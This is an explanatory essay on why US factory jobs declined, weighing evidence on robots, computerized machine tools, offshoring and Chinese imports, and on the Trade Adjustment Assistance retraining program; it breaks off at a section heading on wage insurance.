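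Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, find that growth in output per hour fell from about 3.5 percent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022. Atalay and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown in total factor productivity to computers, but Lashkari and Pearce find a slowdown across large and small companies and in many industries.

Weak output has been the main limit on the recovery in factory jobs since 2010. In the third quarter of 2026, factories produced only 0.5 percent more than in 2017, according to FRED's *Manufacturing Sector* data series. *US Manufacturing Employment Growing Faster Than Output*, from ITIF, a think tank that favors government support for advanced industries, reports that factory employment rose by 9.4 percent between 2010 and 2025 while output rose by only 5.1 percent, so output per worker fell by about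 4 percent. If rising productivity had been the main thing holding down employment, jobs should have come back quickly once productivity stopped rising, but factories regained only about a fifth of the jobs they had lost in the 2000s.

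## Industrial robots and factory employment

Productivity figures can't show how many factory jobs automation eliminated. A more direct method is to count one kind of machine and compare employment in places more and less exposed to it. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known study to use this method, estimates that by 2007 industrial robots had reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs.

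The study uses an industry federation's definition of a robot as a machine that works automatically, can do several kinds of task and can be reprogrammed. A welding arm at a car plant meets this definition, but a loom that can only weave or a crane that needs an operator does not. US companies had about 120,000 more robots in 2007 than in 1993, or roughly one more for every thousand workers in the economy. The car industry uses 38 percent of all robots, and electronics comes next with 15 percent.

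### How a machine can reduce or increase employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks. To make a metal chair, a factory has to cut, weld, paint and pack, and at first people do all of this. When robots can weld and paint more cheaply than people, the factory needs fewer workers for each chair (the displacement effect). But chairs also become cheaper to make, so the factory may sell more of them and need more people to cut and pack (the productivity effect).

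Suppose a factory employs 100 people and sells chairs at cost, for $100 each. Twenty of the workers weld and paint, which costs $12 a chair, and robots take over their work. Every 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 5 percent. Whether the factory ends up employing more or fewer people depends on what the robots cost.

| | Expensive robots | Cheap robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robots per chair | $10 | $4 |
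| New price of a chair | $98 | $92 |
| Change in sales | +10% | +40% |
| Workers needed | 88 | 112 |

The factory would need only 80 workers at the old level of sales, so sales would have to grow by 25 percent for employment to get back to 100. Robots that are barely cheaper than workers are the worst for employment, because they replace as many people as cheap robots do but hardly lower the product's price.

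Sales respond this strongly only because the factory can take customers from its competitors. If every chair factory bought the same cheap robots, none would have a price advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industry's total sales grow roughly in proportion to the fall in its prices. On that assumption, the factory's sales would rise by about 9 percent, leaving it with 87 workers even with the cheap robots. Some of the productivity effect would appear elsewhere, as customers spent their savings from cheaper chairs on other things.

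A factory that installs robots may need people to program and repair them. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo call the extra demand for labor that new tasks create the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

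Much investment in machinery has no displacement effect. If the chair factory replaces an old painting robot with a faster one, its costs fall and nobody loses work. In the model, this kind of investment always raises employment and wages.

### Comparing places by their exposure to robots

Nobody had counted the robots in each American town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each commuting zone's exposure from its mix of industries and each industry's increase in robots per thousand workers. Autor and colleagues had used a similar method for Chinese imports. The calculation covers 19 industries and 722 commuting zones. It uses local employment shares from 1970, before robots had spread, and makes a small adjustment for growth in each industry's output.

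The increases in robots are those in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden between 1993 and 2007. American companies sometimes buy robots because of problems at home. A car company might automate because its union has won higher wages, which could reduce employment on their own. Robot purchases in the five European countries are less likely to reflect such problems, and these countries were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, so their purchases are a better guide to what robots had become able to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was too far ahead to be a good guide to American adoption.

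Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robot adoption as an instrument for American adoption. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. One robot per thousand workers is roughly the difference in exposure between Omaha, at the 25th percentile, and Pittsburgh, at the 75th. Detroit was far more exposed, with about nine more robots per thousand workers than West Palm Beach, Florida.

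The employment estimate implies that each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that one robot does the work of about three people, and the other losses come from lower local spending. Before they scale their estimates to the number of robots in the US, manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio. Construction, shops and personal services account for most of the remainder.

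Welders, assemblers, machinists and material handlers lost the most jobs. Employment fell more among men, who lost mainly factory jobs, than among women, who lost mainly jobs outside factories. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work, and few people seem to have moved away. Most of these effects resemble those in places that competed with Chinese imports.

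Wages fell mainly among low and middle earners. Even workers with master's degrees or doctorates did not gain, although other computer technology has often helped highly educated workers.

### From local losses to a national total

The local estimates leave out benefits that reach every zone. When robots in Detroit make cars cheaper, families in Omaha save money too, and shareholders across the country receive some of the profits. Some of that money creates jobs. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added these gains using a general equilibrium model, the estimated harm fell by nearly half.

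| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Local, compared with other zones | National |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | 3.3 |
| Jobs lost to 120,000 robots | 756,000 | 400,000 |

(The 756,000 is what the local estimate would imply if there were no gains to share.)

The national figures are less reliable because they depend on assumptions about the economy, including that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that reasonable changes to these assumptions make little difference, but their preferred estimate of the national effect on employment fell from 0.34 points in the 2017 draft of *Robots and Jobs* to 0.20 in the published paper. The local effect was 0.37 points in the draft and almost the same in the published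 paper, so the difference must come almost entirely from how they modeled the national economy.

The draft gave a larger estimate that still circulates. The World Economic Forum's *This is why the US isn't ready for automation* (2017) reported that robots had eliminated "up to 670,000 American jobs." The published estimate of 400,000 replaces the draft's figure.

Both numbers include jobs in shops, construction and other services, so neither can be compared directly with the 5.7 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010. If manufacturing's share of the national loss was the same as its share of the local loss, a little over a third, robots eliminated about 140,000 factory jobs between 1993 and 2007, equal to 2.5 percent of the 5.7 million. Starting from the 756,000 instead would give about 270,000, or 5 percent. These estimates are rough and the periods don't match, but there were too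 few robots to be a main cause of the collapse unless the estimates are many times too low. By comparison, Acemoglu, Autor and others attributed 560,000 lost factory jobs to direct competition from Chinese imports.

Robots have spread since then, but more slowly than some people expected. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group described an aggressive scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that this would mean 5.25 more robots per thousand US workers and an employment-to-population ratio about 1 percentage point lower. The United States had 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, according to federation figures in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). That implies about 390,000 robots, or roughly 2.5 per thousand workers in the whole economy, so the entire stock was about half the size of the increase in that scenario. Companies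 installed another 38,400 in 2025, about one for every 4,000 workers.

### How well the American result holds up

The biggest worry about the study is how heavily it depends on the car industry. The industry's share of local employment explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots, and the industry carries between 50 and 90 percent of the weight in the main estimates. The study could therefore be comparing car-making areas with everywhere else, and if those areas did badly for some other reason, the estimates would wrongly count that as an effect of robots.

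This study also lacks the many separate shocks that Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel call for. It covers 19 industries, one of which dominates, while the research on Chinese imports covered hundreds.

Acemoglu and Restrepo responded by estimating the effect of car industry robots separately from that of all other robots. One more car industry robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.46 points, compared with 0.37 points for other robots. Both effects are statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The result also holds when they leave out the ten or so most exposed zones, including Detroit and Lansing, and when they control for imports from Mexico and for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. This is fairly good evidence that the fall in employment was not due only to car industry robots. The evidence on wages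 outside the car industry is weaker, and in some versions the effect is not statistically significant.

Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the zones that later had the most exposure to robots changed about as much as they did elsewhere. This makes a long-running decline an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a new problem that began after 1990.

Chinese imports are not a likely explanation either. The correlation between an industry's adoption of robots and the growth of Chinese imports was only 0.15, and within manufacturing it was −0.39. Robots went mainly to makers of cars, plastics, chemicals and metal products, while Chinese competition was strongest in goods like clothing, furniture and toys. Adding Chinese imports and routine jobs to the analysis changed the estimated effect of robots on employment from 0.43 to 0.45 points.

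In the same analysis, growth in Chinese imports lowered the local employment-to-population ratio by about 1 percentage point, roughly 2.5 times as much as growth in robots did.

Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, the estimated effect of robots on employment is about 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages about 40 percent larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some jobs may have come back as wages fell. Companies that install robots may buy other labor-saving technology at the same time, such as digital systems for monitoring production. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in their 2017 draft that the estimate might then include the effects of that technology. In that case, the harm done by robots themselves would be even smaller.

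### Companies and countries where employment did not fall

Companies that buy robots often hire more people. In a study of French manufacturers by Acemoglu and coauthors, described in Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, companies that added robots became more productive and profitable, but total employment in their industries declined. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Spain, where companies with robots also grew at their competitors' expense.

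The chair example would lead us to expect this. One factory with cheap robots goes from 100 workers to 112, and some of its new customers come from factories without robots, which then lay people off. Someone who studied only the companies with robots would conclude that robots create jobs. But research on Dutch companies found that workers lost jobs even at the firms that automated.

Evidence from Germany and Japan is a more serious challenge. In Germany, each additional robot eliminated about two factory jobs, but service jobs grew enough that total local employment did not fall. More of the decline in factory jobs came from young people not entering manufacturing than from layoffs. In Japan, companies bought more robots as they became cheaper, and employment in those industries rose. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026)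 summarizes both studies.

Evidence from Germany weakens the case that robots necessarily reduce total employment, but it supports the American finding that they eliminate factory jobs. Few young people entered German factories, a pattern similar to that in US towns exposed to Chinese imports.

Reviews that combine many studies find that robots have little effect on employment or wages on average. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) collected 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies. The overall effect was minimal, but results tended to be worse in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect on wages close to zero. It also found signs that researchers or journals favored negative results in work on the United States, which is a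 reason for some caution about the American wage estimates.

Robots also seem to have raised productivity less than their promoters hoped. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, reviewed more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small gain, along with strong evidence that positive results were more likely to be published. In the task model, small productivity gains are bad for workers, as in the example of the chair factory with expensive robots.

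The small average effect on employment is therefore a little puzzling. It may partly reflect which countries adopt the most robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in other work that countries with quickly aging populations, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, adopt more robots because they have fewer middle-aged production workers. A robot that takes over a retiring welder's job when nobody is available to replace him does not put anyone out of work. Germany and Japan also have stronger unions and more job protection than the United States, which could lead companies to move workers to other tasks instead of laying them off. It is unclear from these studies how much each difference matters.

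### Automation that robot counts leave out

Robots are only one form of automation. The federation's count excludes software and single-purpose machines, such as those that assemble circuit boards or retrieve goods in automated warehouses. It also excludes computer-controlled machine tools, which changed metalworking well before robots became common.

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a drill, cuts or bends metal into parts. Until the 1970s, a skilled machinist usually guided it by hand, turning wheels and levers to follow an engineer's drawing. A computer-controlled tool follows a program instead. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) studies what happened to workers as these tools spread.

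Boustan and colleagues started with a 1958 survey of the tools in American metalworking plants. Some types of tool were much easier to computerize than others. In Japan, computer-controlled models made up half of lathe exports by 1976 but did not reach half of grinding machine exports until around 1992. An industry that had relied on lathes in 1958 was therefore more exposed to computerization than one that had relied on grinding machines. To avoid measuring American demand, they tracked the spread of computer-controlled tools through exports from Japan, Germany and Italy. Aircraft makers were among the most exposed and car makers among the least, so Seattle had a different experience from Detroit, even though both depended on heavy manufacturing.

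The table shows how employment in an industry changed with 10 percentage points more exposure, about the gap between aircraft and cars in 1990.

| Group of workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Production workers | about −11% |
| Workers with a high school education or less | −14% to −21% |
| College graduates | about +19% |
| All workers | about −6% (not statistically significant) |

Between 1970 and 2000, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points across commuting zones. It fell by an extra 3.2 points in zones where exposure to the new tools was one standard deviation higher. Boustan and colleagues conclude that the tools explain about two-thirds of the average fall. That conclusion has the same weakness as the national estimates of jobs lost to Chinese imports, which are scaled up from local losses.

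Total employment in the more exposed zones hardly changed, however, and manufacturing employment as a whole fell by only about 0.35 points. Computer control did not spread to woodworking and plastics until decades later, so a machinist who lost a job making metal parts could often find work at another kind of factory. Workers who lost jobs to robots after 2000 had fewer such openings because factories were cutting jobs in every region.

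Unions may also have helped. In the early 1970s, 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to a union, and the job losses were concentrated among nonmembers. When General Motors planned to install computer-controlled tools at its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union accepted them and negotiated buyouts and job guarantees. By 2010, when robots were spreading, only about 10 percent of metalworkers were union members.

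Some workers went back to school. When exposure rose by 10 points, the share of men in the industry enrolled in higher education rose by 2.5 points, from an average of about 5 percent. Most of the increase was in full-time study for four-year degrees. The survey data don't follow these men afterward, so we don't know how many got better jobs as a result.

Boustan and colleagues place the employment effect of computerized machine tools between those of electrification and industrial robots. When factories switched to electric power in the early twentieth century, productivity rose so much that total employment grew. Computerized tools left total employment about the same, and robots seem to have reduced it, at least in the United States. The effects of one technology are therefore a poor guide to those of the next.

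The machine tools had much of their effect before 2000, when total factory employment was fairly steady, so they are unlikely to explain the sudden fall that followed. There were too few robots to explain it. Software and single-purpose machines could have eliminated more jobs, but no count of them is as good as the count of robots, and the total effect of automation on factory employment in the 2000s remains unknown.

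## Offshoring by US manufacturers, and how far the causes can be separated

American companies moved some of the factory jobs lost after 2000 to other countries. Moving work abroad also lowers a company's costs, and if the company then sells more, it may hire Americans for the work it keeps at home. The net loss of American jobs can therefore be smaller than the number of jobs moved.

Suppose a sofa company has 100 American workers. Forty sew covers, and the other 60 build frames, design sofas and sell them. The company opens a sewing plant in Mexico and lays off the 40 sewers. If lower prices then raise its sales by 25 percent, it needs 75 American workers for the remaining work, 25 fewer than before. Sales would have to rise by two-thirds to bring the total back to 100.

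Expanding a foreign plant can add American jobs, even if opening the plant eliminated some. For example, a manufacturer that moved its sewing to Mexico years ago might have 60 American workers left. If the Mexican plant becomes cheaper to run and the company's sales rise by 10 percent, it could hire six more Americans and lay off nobody.

Some foreign plants don't replace American work. Oldenski (2019) points out that a company may build a plant abroad to reach customers it could hardly serve otherwise, and that the extra business can help its employees at home. For example, a plant in Poland might use designs from the company's North Carolina office to make sofas that would cost too much to ship from North Carolina.

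### Two studies of multinationals

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2020), in *Multinationals, Offshoring and the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing*, found that US multinationals accounted for 41 percent of the fall in American factory employment between 1993 and 2011, more than their share of factory jobs. They combined Census Bureau records of individual plants with data on each plant's owner and the owner's imports.

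Employment growth was lower at the multinationals' plants than at similar plants with other owners. Plants that became part of a multinational lost jobs, while their parent companies bought more parts and materials from abroad. Boehm and colleagues use a model of how companies choose suppliers to conclude that, on balance, these imports replaced American workers.

The 41 percent is the share of job losses that happened at multinationals, which could be very different from the share that offshoring caused. A multinational might also close a plant because it has automated another one, or because a Chinese competitor has taken its customers.

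Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, found a more positive effect. When a US multinational employs 10 percent more people at its foreign affiliates (the businesses it owns abroad), employment at the American parent rises by 1.3 percent. The average company in their data had about 3,100 workers abroad and 6,500 at home, so a 10 percent increase abroad would mean roughly 310 more workers there and 85 more at home.

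Kovak and colleagues used tax treaties to estimate how offshoring affects US employment, because the treaties made foreign affiliates cheaper to run without directly affecting the American parent. A simple comparison of hiring at home and abroad would have made offshoring look much better than their estimate does, because a company whose products are selling well tends to hire in both places.

At the time, the United States taxed companies on their worldwide profits but gave them a credit for taxes paid abroad, up to the amount of US tax on the same profits. Suppose an affiliate earned $100 and the US tax rate was 35 percent. The host country took 30 percent of the profit, then 25 percent of the remaining $70 when the affiliate paid it to its parent. Foreign taxes came to $47.50, but the credit covered only $35. If a treaty cut the tax on the payment from 25 to 15 percent, as India's did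 in 1990, foreign taxes fell to $40.50.

Kovak and colleagues studied 3,436 companies outside the service sector from 1987 to 2007. Within each industry, they compared companies that had affiliates in countries with new tax treaties to companies without such affiliates. US employment followed similar trends in both groups before the treaties. Afterward, it grew faster at the companies with affiliates in treaty countries, but only in industries with specialized or branded products, where affiliates earn more profits and royalties for governments to tax. In those industries, a treaty raised employment at the affected affiliates by about 28 percent.

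This pattern helps separate the effect of the treaties from that of other market reforms, which some countries, including India, were making around the same time. Those reforms should have helped makers of standardized goods too, but there was no sign that they did. The pattern also limits the results to industries with specialized products. If the treaties lowered costs for the American parents as well as their affiliates, the true effect on US employment is smaller than the estimate.

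The gains nearly disappear when other companies in the industry are included. In an earlier version of the study, Oldenski and her coauthors found that employment rose by 1.8 percent at the parent company but by only 0.14 percent across the whole US industry. Employment fell slightly at non-multinational companies in the same industry when the foreign affiliates sold goods to their American parents. For example, an American workshop that sewed covers for the sofa company could lose its orders this way without moving any jobs abroad itself.

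The same version of the study found a 0.67 percent rise in employment across whole metropolitan areas, perhaps because growing multinationals bring business to other local industries. Places with few multinationals are more likely to lose jobs, since they have the multinationals' suppliers and competitors but not their headquarters. US employment did not measurably change at companies that opened new affiliates in the treaty countries.

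### Why the two studies disagree

The studies count different jobs. Suppose a company moves a production line abroad and lays off 30 factory workers, then grows and hires 40 people in design, sales and management at its US headquarters. Boehm and colleagues count only jobs at manufacturing plants, so they would record a loss of 30. Kovak and colleagues count everyone the company employs in the United States, so they would record a gain of 10.

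Kovak and colleagues give two further reasons why their results differ from those of Boehm and colleagues. The Kovak data don't show companies before they became multinationals, so they miss the layoffs when a company opens its first foreign plant. They also miss purchases from foreign suppliers that the American company doesn't own. Boehm and colleagues could observe both, and both are likely to reduce American employment.

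The study by Boehm and colleagues is more relevant to the decline in factory jobs. It suggests that offshoring contributed to the decline but doesn't give a reliable count of the jobs lost. Kovak and colleagues give good reason to doubt that offshoring greatly reduced total US employment. However, their evidence comes from a modest tax cut for affiliates in countries like Mexico and Thailand, which may be a poor guide to what happened when companies closed American plants and started buying from China.

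In either case, the gains and losses often fell on different people. The 40 new jobs at headquarters don't help a 50-year-old sewing machine operator much, especially if those jobs are in another state. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that many companies cut factory jobs while expanding in services.

### Places exposed to imports and places exposed to computers

Chinese imports and workplace computers spread during the same decades, so economists could easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), compared their effects across 722 commuting zones. They measured exposure to imports in dollars per worker, as in their 2013 paper, and exposure to computers by the share of local workers in routine occupations. They scored each occupation like this:

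routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

The task scores run from 0 to 10 and come from a 1977 government dictionary of occupations. Suppose a bookkeeper scores 8 for routine tasks, 2 for manual tasks and 4 for abstract ones, while a mechanic scores 3, 6 and 4. The bookkeeper's routine intensity is 0 and the mechanic's is about −2.1, so the bookkeeper's job is easier to computerize. The occupations with the highest routine intensity, which employed a third of all workers in 1980, count as routine.

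Weighted by population, the correlation between an area's exposure to import competition and its concentration of routine jobs was only −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007. Import competition was concentrated in areas that made labor-intensive goods such as furniture, toys and shoes, many of them in states like Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. Routine jobs were common in some factory regions and also in New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles, which had many clerical workers in banking and insurance.

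The next table compares zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of each kind of exposure between 1990 and 2007. It gives the difference per decade in the share of working-age people with each type of job, in percentage points. Autor and colleagues measured exposure to computers separately for manufacturing and for the rest of the economy.

| Type of job | More exposed to computers | More exposed to Chinese imports |
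|---|---|---|
| Factories: production workers | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Factories: managers, professionals and technicians | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| Factories: clerical and sales workers | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Factories: all other occupations | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| **All factory jobs** | **+0.08** | **−0.56** |
| Elsewhere: managers, professionals and technicians | +0.64 | +0.07 |
| Elsewhere: clerical, sales and production workers | −0.59 | −0.10 |
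| Elsewhere: all other occupations | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| **All jobs outside factories** | **+0.29** | **−0.22** |

Imports reduced factory employment in almost every occupation. About half of the losses were among production workers, and most of the rest were among managers, professionals and technicians. When a furniture plant closes, its accountant and engineer lose their jobs along with the production workers.

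Computers seem to have changed which jobs people did. The clearest sign is the fall in routine jobs outside factories, many of them clerical. The estimates suggest that growth in managerial, professional and technical jobs offset this fall.

The two also affected different workers. Imports reduced employment among men and women, both younger and older, with the largest losses among people who had never been to college. In zones with more routine jobs, women's employment rate fell by 1.8 percentage points per decade compared with less exposed zones, while men's did not measurably change. Men who lost routine work seem to have had more success than women in getting managerial and technical jobs.

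The estimates for computers are much less certain than those for imports. The computer estimates in the table add up to a small gain in total employment, but the study's main comparison implies a loss of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.9-point loss from imports. Neither total for computers is statistically significant, while the loss from imports clearly is. The study is good evidence that imports reduced employment in exposed places, but it doesn't show that computers had no effect.

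The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. Computers changed the mix of factory jobs most in the 1980s and least in the 2000s, while the effect of imports on factories grew as imports rose. Outside factories, the effect of computers kept growing from the 1980s through the 2000s. The computerization of routine work therefore poorly explains the sudden loss of factory jobs after 2000.

This measure shows where people did work that computers could take over, but not which employers bought computers. It could also easily miss a new machine that does a job requiring physical skill. The research on robots fills part of this gap.

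### What plant records can't settle

In a 2018 paper, Fort, Pierce and Schott used records of individual companies and plants to examine the causes of the job losses. They concluded that the evidence supports both trade and technology as explanations, but that it is difficult to estimate how much each contributed. Output fell along with employment in some industries, which points to trade, and rose in others, which points to technology.

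Most of the net job loss came from companies that closed plants but stayed in business, and employment records alone can't show why they closed them. Suppose a company with two chair factories closes the older one and lays off 200 people. Its employment records would be the same whether it had automated the newer factory to make all the chairs there, started buying chairs from China to sell under its own name, or lost half its customers to Chinese competitors.

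Records of the company's imports and machinery purchases would help. If it began importing chairs just as it closed the factory, offshoring is the obvious explanation. If it bought a lot of machinery for its other factory, automation is more likely. But neither record would show why the company acted when it did. It might have kept both factories for another ten years if Chinese chairs had not been so cheap.

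### How one cause leads to another

Offshored production often comes back as an import. Covers that the sofa company brings home from its Mexican plant count as imports, just as a Mexican competitor's covers do. The Kovak working paper cites Census Bureau figures showing that more than 40 percent of US imports are between related companies, such as a parent and its affiliate. This shows how much trade takes place inside companies, but it is a poor measure of offshoring because it includes a Japanese carmaker's shipments to its American subsidiary and leaves out purchases from independent foreign suppliers.

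Estimates of jobs lost to Chinese imports therefore include some jobs lost to offshoring to China. A study that measures all furniture imports from China, for example, counts Chinese companies' own brands together with furniture that an American company used to make in Virginia.

Import competition can also lead a company to automate, as it did with Marlin, the Baltimore basket maker. If such a company replaces workers with machines, the lost jobs count as losses from imports in a comparison of places or industries, because those jobs would not have disappeared at that time without the competition.

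Technology can cause offshoring too. A company that can send designs electronically and track shipments has less reason to keep its factory close to its headquarters. Autor and colleagues also note that many tasks suit both computers and foreign workers, because work that follows explicit rules is easier to program and to hand over to someone far away. But some work that doesn't follow explicit rules can also be done abroad, such as a doctor reading an American patient's X-ray.

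### Why the percentages don't add up

The causes interact, so there may be no single correct way to divide the job losses between them, even with perfect data. Suppose a chair factory starts with 100 workers. The table shows how many it would employ in four situations.

| | No new machines | New machines available |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese competition | 100 | 90 |
| Chinese competition | 70 | 40 |

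The machines are expensive, so the owner would buy only a few without Chinese competition, but with it has to automate most of the factory to survive. The machines become available and the competition arrives, and the factory loses 60 jobs.

Without Chinese competition, the factory would have 90 workers instead of 40, so an economist studying imports could correctly attribute 50 of the 60 lost jobs to them, or 83 percent. Without the machines, it would have 70 workers, so an economist studying automation could correctly attribute 30 of the lost jobs to it, or 50 percent. The two shares add up to 133 percent.

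Starting from the original factory gives different answers. Competition alone would have eliminated 30 jobs and machines alone 10, or 50 percent and 17 percent of the 60 jobs lost. The remaining 20 disappeared only because both happened. One could assign half of those 20 to each cause, but that split is a bookkeeping rule and adds no information about the factory.

The published percentages overlap and cannot be added together as shares of the total loss. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of lost factory jobs to Chinese imports, Boehm and colleagues find that 41 percent of the decline occurred at multinationals, and Hicks and Devaraj attribute 87.8 percent of the losses to productivity. The sum is about 154 percent. The figures cover different years, and only the first is an estimate of how many jobs would have survived without a particular shock. The second describes who owned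 the plants, and the third comes from an equation with serious flaws. A multinational's furniture plant that closed because of Chinese competition could count toward all three.

Subtracting the share of losses attributed to Chinese imports also doesn't isolate the share caused by automation. If Chinese imports account for a quarter of the losses, the other three-quarters include the effects of recessions, weak demand and imports from other countries as well as automation, while the quarter attributed to China already includes some jobs lost to automation and offshoring.

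Economists can separate the initial shocks fairly well. Chinese competition, robots and the computerization of routine work affected different places and industries, so economists can estimate the effect of each on the places exposed to it. The evidence that Chinese competition caused large factory job losses in the 2000s is stronger than the evidence that robots or computerization did.

The effects of how companies responded to Chinese competition are much harder to separate. One clear question is how many factory jobs the United States would have had in 2007 if Chinese exports had grown more slowly. The answer would include the effects of any automation and offshoring that the competition caused. The question of how many jobs were lost to automation is less clear, because the answer depends on whether the imports that led companies to automate would still have arrived.

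## Trade Adjustment Assistance and other help for displaced workers

From 1962 to 2022, the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program helped people who had lost their jobs because of trade. Its officials had to decide, plant by plant, whether trade had caused the job losses, which economists still find hard to determine for the country as a whole. Two careful studies suggest that the help was valuable, but it reached few of the people who lost factory jobs. Some members of Congress now want to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and one bill calls for a study of a program modeled partly on TAA.

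### How the program worked

Within a year of a layoff, a group of three or more workers could petition the Department of Labor for help. Their union, their employer or a state career center could also file for them. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) reports that workers filed 38 percent of petitions and companies 36 percent.

An investigator in Washington then looked for one of three things:

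- Competition from imports had reduced the plant's sales.
- The company had moved production abroad.
- The plant was a supplier or customer of a business affected in one of these ways (from 2002).

Investigators could subpoena company records and usually decided on a petition within 60 days. If they approved it, everyone laid off from the plant over about three years qualified, regardless of who had filed. Petitions from 1974 to 2016 covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, about 63 percent of whom were approved.

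If a furniture plant closes because stores have switched to Chinese suppliers, its workers qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and so do people laid off from the sawmill that sold the plant its lumber. A cook at the diner across the road doesn't qualify, even if the diner closes because its customers have lost their jobs.

The program paid for up to three years of training, typically about $7,500 a year. People in training could also collect unemployment benefits, typically about $15,000 a year, for up to three years instead of the usual 26 weeks. Most took vocational courses, and fewer than 1 percent trained on the job. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common jobs they trained for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, so some factory workers were retraining for routine office work that computers were already starting to replace.

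Workers aged 50 or older could instead choose wage insurance, which made up part of the difference if their new job paid less than their old one. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get half the gap, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Payments stopped at a total of $10,000, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

### How many workers it reached

TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Around 200,000 people received services in 2010, after factories had cut 2.3 million jobs in just over two years. Many of those losses had nothing to do with trade, but the program also missed many eligible people. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 percent of workers offered the benefits used them.

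Wage insurance was smaller still. Just over 30,000 people received it between 2009 and 2021, and they got about $5,600 each on average.

The program ended because Congress didn't renew it. The 2015 law that last extended it narrowed its rules from July 2021 and stopped new approvals in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. People already receiving benefits could keep them. But workers laid off after the July 2022 deadline lost their eligibility even if their petition had been approved. They included about 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee.

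By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for a decision, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). The department can't legally investigate them. In September 2026 its website still had instructions for sending in a petition by fax or email, along with a notice that the department had been unable to certify anyone since July 2022.

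### Whether retraining raised earnings

Comparing people who sign up for training with people who don't would be misleading, because those who sign up may be more motivated. Hyman avoided this problem by using the large differences in how often investigators approved petitions. The department assigned cases largely by workload, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on luck. Getting an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points.

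In "Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?", Benjamin Hyman followed about 300,000 laid-off workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions were denied. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from spending more time employed.

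The gain faded, and by the tenth year approved workers were earning no more per year than the others. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. The gain lasted in states where people trained for longer, which fits this explanation, although those states may have differed in other ways.

Hyman estimates a return of 0 to 9.1 percent a year after counting the cost of training, the extra unemployment benefits and the earnings people gave up. He considers this a minimum, partly because many approved workers never used the benefits.

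That argument also gives a reason to doubt the $50,000. If only 45 percent of approved workers took part and the others gained nothing, participants must have gained about $110,000 each on average, or four times what the average worker in the study earned in a year before the layoff. This seems too large for a vocational course. Participation may have been higher in Hyman's sample, because he chose workers who were likely to train, but it is still easier to believe that approved workers gained something than that they gained $50,000.

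The design has other limits:

- It measures the effect on borderline cases, in which a strict investigator and a lenient one would disagree. Workers whose jobs had clearly gone to China might have gained more or less.
- It can't fully separate the effect of training from that of the extra unemployment benefits.
- Some trained workers may have taken jobs that other local people would otherwise have got.

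An earlier evaluation by Schochet and others found little benefit, but it followed people for only four years, and many of them finished training during the Great Recession.

### What wage insurance added

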